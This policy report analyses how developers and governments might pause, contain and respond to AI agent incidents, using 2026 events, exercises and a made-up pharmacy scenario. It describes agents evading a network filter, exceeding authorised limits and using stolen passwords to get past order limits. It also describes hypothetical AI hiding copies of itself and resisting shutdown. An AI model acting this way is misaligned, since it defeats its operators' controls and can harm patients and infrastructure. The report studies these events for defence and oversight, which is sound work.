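China can act earlier and with less public argument. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Authorities can order a provider to correct violations and, in serious cases, to suspend its service. The rules focus largely on content and don't cover companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer's internal tests therefore probably fall into much the same gap as an American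 developer's in Europe.

### What stopped work in 2026

Developers themselves made the decisions that most clearly interrupted work on advanced models in 2026:

- **In August**, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.
- **Also in August**, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.
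- **In September**, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models.
- **In late September**, OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

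These decisions had two advantages over legal measures. They could take effect quickly, because the companies controlled the computers, and they applied to work inside the laboratory, where the incidents had begun.

Their weakness is that the same company decided when to start, what to include and when to stop. No regulator could check whether the agents were idle or require evidence before work resumed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so dropping the earlier version delayed a new model by weeks. That may have been long enough to fix the problem, but outsiders had little basis for judging.

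The pauses followed damaging publicity and, in September, growing pressure from lawmakers and regulators, so they shouldn't be treated as purely voluntary. The companies might have been slower to stop without this scrutiny, though the available evidence can't separate its effect from that of their own concern about safety. A government could strengthen such pauses by agreeing with companies in advance on the conditions for restarting and letting an independent evaluator check whether they have been met.

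### What American experts expected to work

A RAND study from before the incidents, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), found little enthusiasm for strict rules among 24 US experts in AI technology and policy. In three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts judged whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures was desirable and feasible as a way to get developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

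| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government restrictions on particular actors |
| | Mandatory safety standards |

The experts were unsure about most of the categories and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest starting with measures that don't need federal action. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers for looking for dangerous flaws in good faith.

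This is useful evidence about what might be achievable in the United States, but weak evidence that strict measures fail to reduce risk. A rule can rank low because Congress would never pass it, even if it would work well. The group was also small, at 24 people, and gave its views about 17 months before the attack on Hugging Face. The events of 2026 support the group's interest in disclosure, since much of what the public knows came from companies' own reports. They offer less support for voluntary standards, because the developers involved already had their own safety policies.

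### The case against early restriction

Even justified restrictions have drawbacks. If a regulator takes a model off the market, hospitals, schools and small companies that have done nothing wrong lose a tool they may depend on. The effect would be greater in Europe than in the United States because Europe relies heavily on American and Chinese models. In the TVN24 report, Virkkunen calls for faster development of European models for that reason.

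The cost of a measure depends heavily on how narrow it is. Suppose a model saves a million workers $5 worth of time each per day. A 30-day ban would cost them $150 million. Requiring a person to approve large payments might affect only 2% of those workers, and would cost at most $3 million over the same period even if they lost the whole benefit. If either measure would fully prevent a loss of $1 billion, the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 15%, whereas a chance above 0.3% is enough to justify the approval rule. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a much stronger argument against a broad ban than against a narrow limit.

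Opponents also warn that restrictions would help China. If American companies stopped work for a year and Chinese companies didn't, the United States could lose its lead, and the most capable models might come from developers that answer to a different government. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country. Open-weight models strengthen it because they trail closed models by only a few months in cyber abilities. If closed models were restricted for longer than that, users might be left with open-weight models that have similar abilities and fewer safeguards.

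Fear of falling behind competitors is a poor argument against logs, isolated test environments or limits on agents' permissions, because these need not slow research much. The Commission also sent its questions to Chinese companies, so European rules don't burden only American ones. Accidents cause delays too, as OpenAI's pauses showed. Virkkunen argues that competition adds to the danger because it tempts companies to release products without enough testing.

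Formal EU proceedings could also increase tensions with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg. The EU should consider this when choosing its methods, for example by giving American authorities early notice of its evidence. But if it dropped a well-founded case for fear of retaliation, companies would learn that they could ignore its rules.

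The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence is weak. None of the 2026 incidents caused harm across a society, and OpenAI found that its agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure under ordinary conditions than in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. Banning a model on this evidence might protect people from something that would never happen, but waiting for a disaster to settle the question would mean acting only after people had been harmed.

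A temporary restriction is a reasonable middle course. A regulator could limit one dangerous function for 14 days, publish its reasons and collect evidence in the meantime. The limit would end automatically unless an official renewed it based on that evidence. This would protect companies from restrictions that continue only because nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting them.

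## Responding to an agent incident that is already spreading

An agent incident can spread within hours, but even urgent legal measures usually take days. Companies control most of the useful means of stopping it, so governments can help mainly by connecting those companies, warning others and keeping essential services running.

### An invented incident in three countries

Suppose a Dutch company uses a Californian developer's model to run AI agents that order medicine for 3,000 pharmacies in the Netherlands, the UK and the US. One Friday evening, a faulty update to a stock-checking tool makes full shelves look empty, and the agents order far too much medicine. The wholesalers' computers reject orders above each pharmacy's limit. One agent then finds other pharmacies' passwords in a shared folder, places the rest of its order in their names and describes the method in a notes field that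 all the company's agents read.

The clock starts when agents at 25 pharmacies are doing this. The number doubles every two hours.

| Hour | Step | Who can act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confirm that agents are involved | Wholesalers, from order records; the Dutch company, from its logs | A wholesaler's right to see those logs |
| 6 | Find the operator and the model | Pharmacies, which know their supplier | A fast way to get records across borders in harder cases |
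| 8–9 | Revoke access | The Dutch company, the wholesalers, the developer | A clear government power to order this within the hour |
| 9 | Isolate affected systems | The owner of each system | One authority for all three countries |
| 10 | Warn others | Cyber agencies, the toolmaker, the developer | A shared list of who uses the tool |
| 10–30 | Keep medicines moving | Pharmacies, wholesalers, health ministries | Staff who have practised ordering by hand |
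| 30–72 | Restore the service | The Dutch company, the wholesalers | An outside check that restarting is safe |
| After 72 | Investigate | Each company, and regulators in their own fields | One investigator with access to all the records |

At hour 4, a British wholesaler notices that orders for insulin have nearly emptied a warehouse. All the passwords are valid, so it first suspects fraud. The orders have arrived seconds apart all evening with almost identical notes, which suggests agents, but only the Dutch company's logs can confirm this. The wholesaler can hold the suspicious orders in the meantime, since that is also the right response to fraud.

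Finding the operator is easy here because the pharmacies have a contract with it. If the agents had run on a rented server and logged in with stolen passwords, investigators would have needed the cloud provider's customer records. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime maintain 24-hour contact points for urgent requests. But the convention is for criminal investigations, and an accident like this one may not involve a crime.

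At hour 8, the Dutch company cancels passwords branch by branch, and the agents switch to those that still work. An hour later, it stops the agents. By then, about 570 pharmacies are affected. The company should have stopped the agents first and then changed every password. If the wholesaler had had an emergency number for the company and the agents had stopped at hour 5, only about 140 pharmacies would have been affected. The company should spend a few minutes copying the agents' logs and memory before it switches anything off, if it can do so without delaying the stop.

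The developer could have stopped every agent at once by suspending the company's access to the model, but this would also have cut off anything else the company ran on it. None of the three governments seems to have a clear power to order a suspension within an hour. The European Commission, for example, can impose interim measures only if there are signs that the model's provider has broken the law, and here the fault lies in a tool.

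The warning at hour 10 can name the tool and version, describe the strange orders and tell users to switch off automatic ordering, without explaining the cause. Meanwhile, pharmacies phone in their orders, and wholesalers ration insulin and cancel excess orders.

Before restarting the agents, the company has to repair the tool and delete the notes, or the agents will read the same instructions and repeat the behaviour. At hour 30, it restarts them at 30 pharmacies, with a person approving each order, and by hour 72 the service is back to normal. The investigation takes longer because the company, the toolmaker, the wholesalers and the developer each hold part of the record.

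### Choosing how much to shut down

The May 2026 containment proposal, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses by the incident's severity and by whether it is accidental or adversarial. An incident is accidental if the harm comes from systems that interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and adversarial if an AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control.

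| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **0**: no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| **1**: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders, separation of national networks, limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
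| **2**: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

Circuit breakers suit accidental incidents, because the harm stops once the systems are disconnected. They trip automatically at a preset limit and are easy to reset. An adversarial system would adapt, so officials escalate step by step, with each step needing more senior approval than the last, and keep every restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In the proposal's hypothetical example, a system hides pieces of itself on consumer devices and restarts when the news suggests that restrictions are ending. No AI system is known to have done this, but the possibility means that lifting a restriction can be as risky as imposing it.

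The pharmacy incident is accidental and belongs in class 0. If the agents had copied themselves to data centres in several countries and resisted removal, it would have become an adversarial class 1 incident. Because shutting off power could itself endanger billions of people, class 2 is reserved for cases where people are about to lose control permanently.

The proposal is a concept by a single researcher, and parts of it are unfinished. It is meant for catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly, yet its class 0 includes incidents that a developer can easily stop. It lists class 2 measures for accidents but describes automatic triggers as generally unsuitable at that level, because a false alarm would be disastrous. It also doesn't explain how responders can tell an accident from an adversary.

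That last gap matters by hour 8, when the pharmacy agents switch passwords. They might be resisting control or just trying to finish their orders. Attempts to copy themselves or hide would be more worrying, because neither would help them order medicine. Until responders know which it is, they could use the mildest measure that stops the harm, as they would for an accident. They could then lift it only after careful checks, as they would with an adversary.

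### The damage a shutdown does

In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution and kept it shut for five days. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and petrol stations in several states ran dry. Much of the public harm came from the response and from panic buying. A network failure at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in July 2022 gives an idea of what a deliberate network shutdown would do, though it had a different cause. More than 12 million customers lost service, card payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services.

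If each pharmacy in the incident fills 200 prescriptions a day and 5% of them depend on same-day delivery, shutting down the wholesalers' ordering computers could delay up to 30,000 prescriptions a day. Stopping the agents would delay few, because staff could still order by phone.

The containment proposal suggests moving to a higher class once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the new measures would cause. Officials who followed this rule would often act too late. Suppose an incident has done $100 million of damage, the damage doubles every day, and a shutdown that would end it costs $1 billion. Acting now brings the total to $1.1 billion. Waiting until the damage reaches $1 billion takes a little over three days and brings the total to $2 billion. Officials should instead compare the cost of the shutdown with the further damage it would prevent. This requires a forecast, because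 if the incident were going to die out at $300 million, waiting would be the right choice.

The proposal also recommends that a circuit breaker disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. This is a good default for an agent that orders stock, but it is dangerous for equipment that keeps a patient alive.

### What crisis exercises have found

RAND has tested how officials might handle much worse events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learnt that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the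 world.

The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter further aggression, for example around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

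In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down particular machines rather than everything, but they doubted that the government could. It would need to know which systems were in use and get many companies, some of them abroad, to cooperate. Two groups also disagreed about the public's role. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

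*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer that the government had funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single developer.

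The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. The scenario involved criminals, so it is better evidence of how governments make decisions than of how to stop agents that act on their own.

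*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a crisis exercise held in Washington on 8 April 2025, one of two the institute used in its work on loss of control. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. They struggled to verify the intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

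Role-play is good at exposing missing plans, phone numbers and powers. It can't show how likely a crisis is or whether a measure would work, because the organisers decide what happens. For example, participants who are told that agents have spread everywhere will naturally ask for backups. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, and only one group consisted entirely of current or former officials. The four runs were also not exact repetitions, because the organisers adjusted the scenario between them.

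But some of the findings have held up. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it in July 2026, and OpenAI didn't realise the agents were its own. A government could also run a technical drill to learn whether a response would be fast enough. For example, it could ask 20 hospitals to revoke an agent's access on a Saturday night and count how many managed it within an hour.

### National plans

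*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It recommends that developers prepare fast containment measures and practise escalating an alarm, and that governments improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources.

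China has the clearest formal arrangement. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, covers AI security incidents under the same system as other emergencies. Higher levels of government generally take charge of more serious emergencies, so it should be clear early on who is responsible. But the system was built largely around emergencies in a particular place, and agents can affect several provinces at once. Including AI in the plan also doesn't prove that anyone has practised stopping an agent.

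**The United Kingdom** is at an earlier stage. On 4 September 2026, a parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister about the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 12 October, the government announced work on serious AI incidents, including loss of control, but it had not yet published a response plan for agents. The National Cyber Security Centre is also looking for partners to build a "Cyber Shield", which SecurityWeek reports is meant to include coordinated detection and response, and action at national level. Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse objects that many breaches come from poor processes and settings that an AI defender wouldn't flag, such as passwords kept in a shared folder.

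**The United States** has no public federal plan specifically for a loss of control over AI agents. Under its existing plan for cyber incidents, the FBI leads the investigation of attackers and CISA helps victims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's playbooks for such incidents. This would help the government respond to an agent that breaks into a network, but it wouldn't establish who could order a developer to switch off a model.

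Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically when an agreed trigger is met. Governments could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to court review. Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries' AI institutes. Such teams would be useful in the pharmacy incident, where each country sees only part of the problem. Automatic powers are riskier, because a badly chosen trigger could give a government powers it doesn't need.

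### The channel between the United States and China

In all four Robot Insurgency runs, participants wanted a way to talk to China about a rogue agent. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet.

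The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

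The two governments also have to decide what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give more warning but could produce a great many notices. The governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff handling minor intrusions and political leaders hearing only about the worst cases.

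Triolo adds that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. For example, the US government can't warn the Chinese government about an agent that a Californian company hasn't reported.

A call would also have to be believable. If American AI agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, since a real attacker could also claim the intrusion was an accident. The caller could support its account by naming the servers involved, saying when the activity would stop and sharing enough of the logs for the other side to check. Both governments would be reluctant to reveal how their companies' models work, so they would need to agree in advance on what a call should include.

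### Resilience and its limits

A pharmacy that can order by phone doesn't need to predict whether its agents will fail because of a bad update, a hacker or a power cut. This is the main argument for spending on resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it, before trying to predict each failure. Jackson bases his version of the argument on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Adding agents makes such systems faster and harder to understand, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal.

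He also argues that resilience can make a country more competitive. Suppose, for illustration, that one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents, while a more careful one gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The careful country comes out $10 billion ahead, so the fastest adopter may not benefit most.

The harm from an outage is roughly its length times the harm per hour without any fallback times the share of the service that has no fallback. If phone orders can replace 90% of the agents' work instead of 50%, the harm falls by four-fifths, whatever caused the outage. According to the containment proposal, leaders will also be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and power.

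Limits on agents help for similar reasons. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where an AI system works, which resources it can reach and which actions it is authorised to take. In the pharmacy incident, separate password stores for each branch would have blocked the workaround even though nobody had predicted it.

Fallbacks are expensive, and staff who no longer practise them will be slow. Backups also fail if an agent has been changing records for months, because the copies will contain the same errors. Using several suppliers protects less than it seems to if they all rely on the same model or tool.

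Resilience can't undo a death or recover data that an agent has already published, so prediction is most valuable for harm that nobody can reverse. Resilience is most useful when people can survive and repair the failure, but it still depends on some warning, since pharmacies can't switch to phone orders until somebody notices that the agents are failing. For most essential services, a government could reasonably begin with fallbacks like phone orders, because it can test them this year and they will be useful even if the feared incident never happens.
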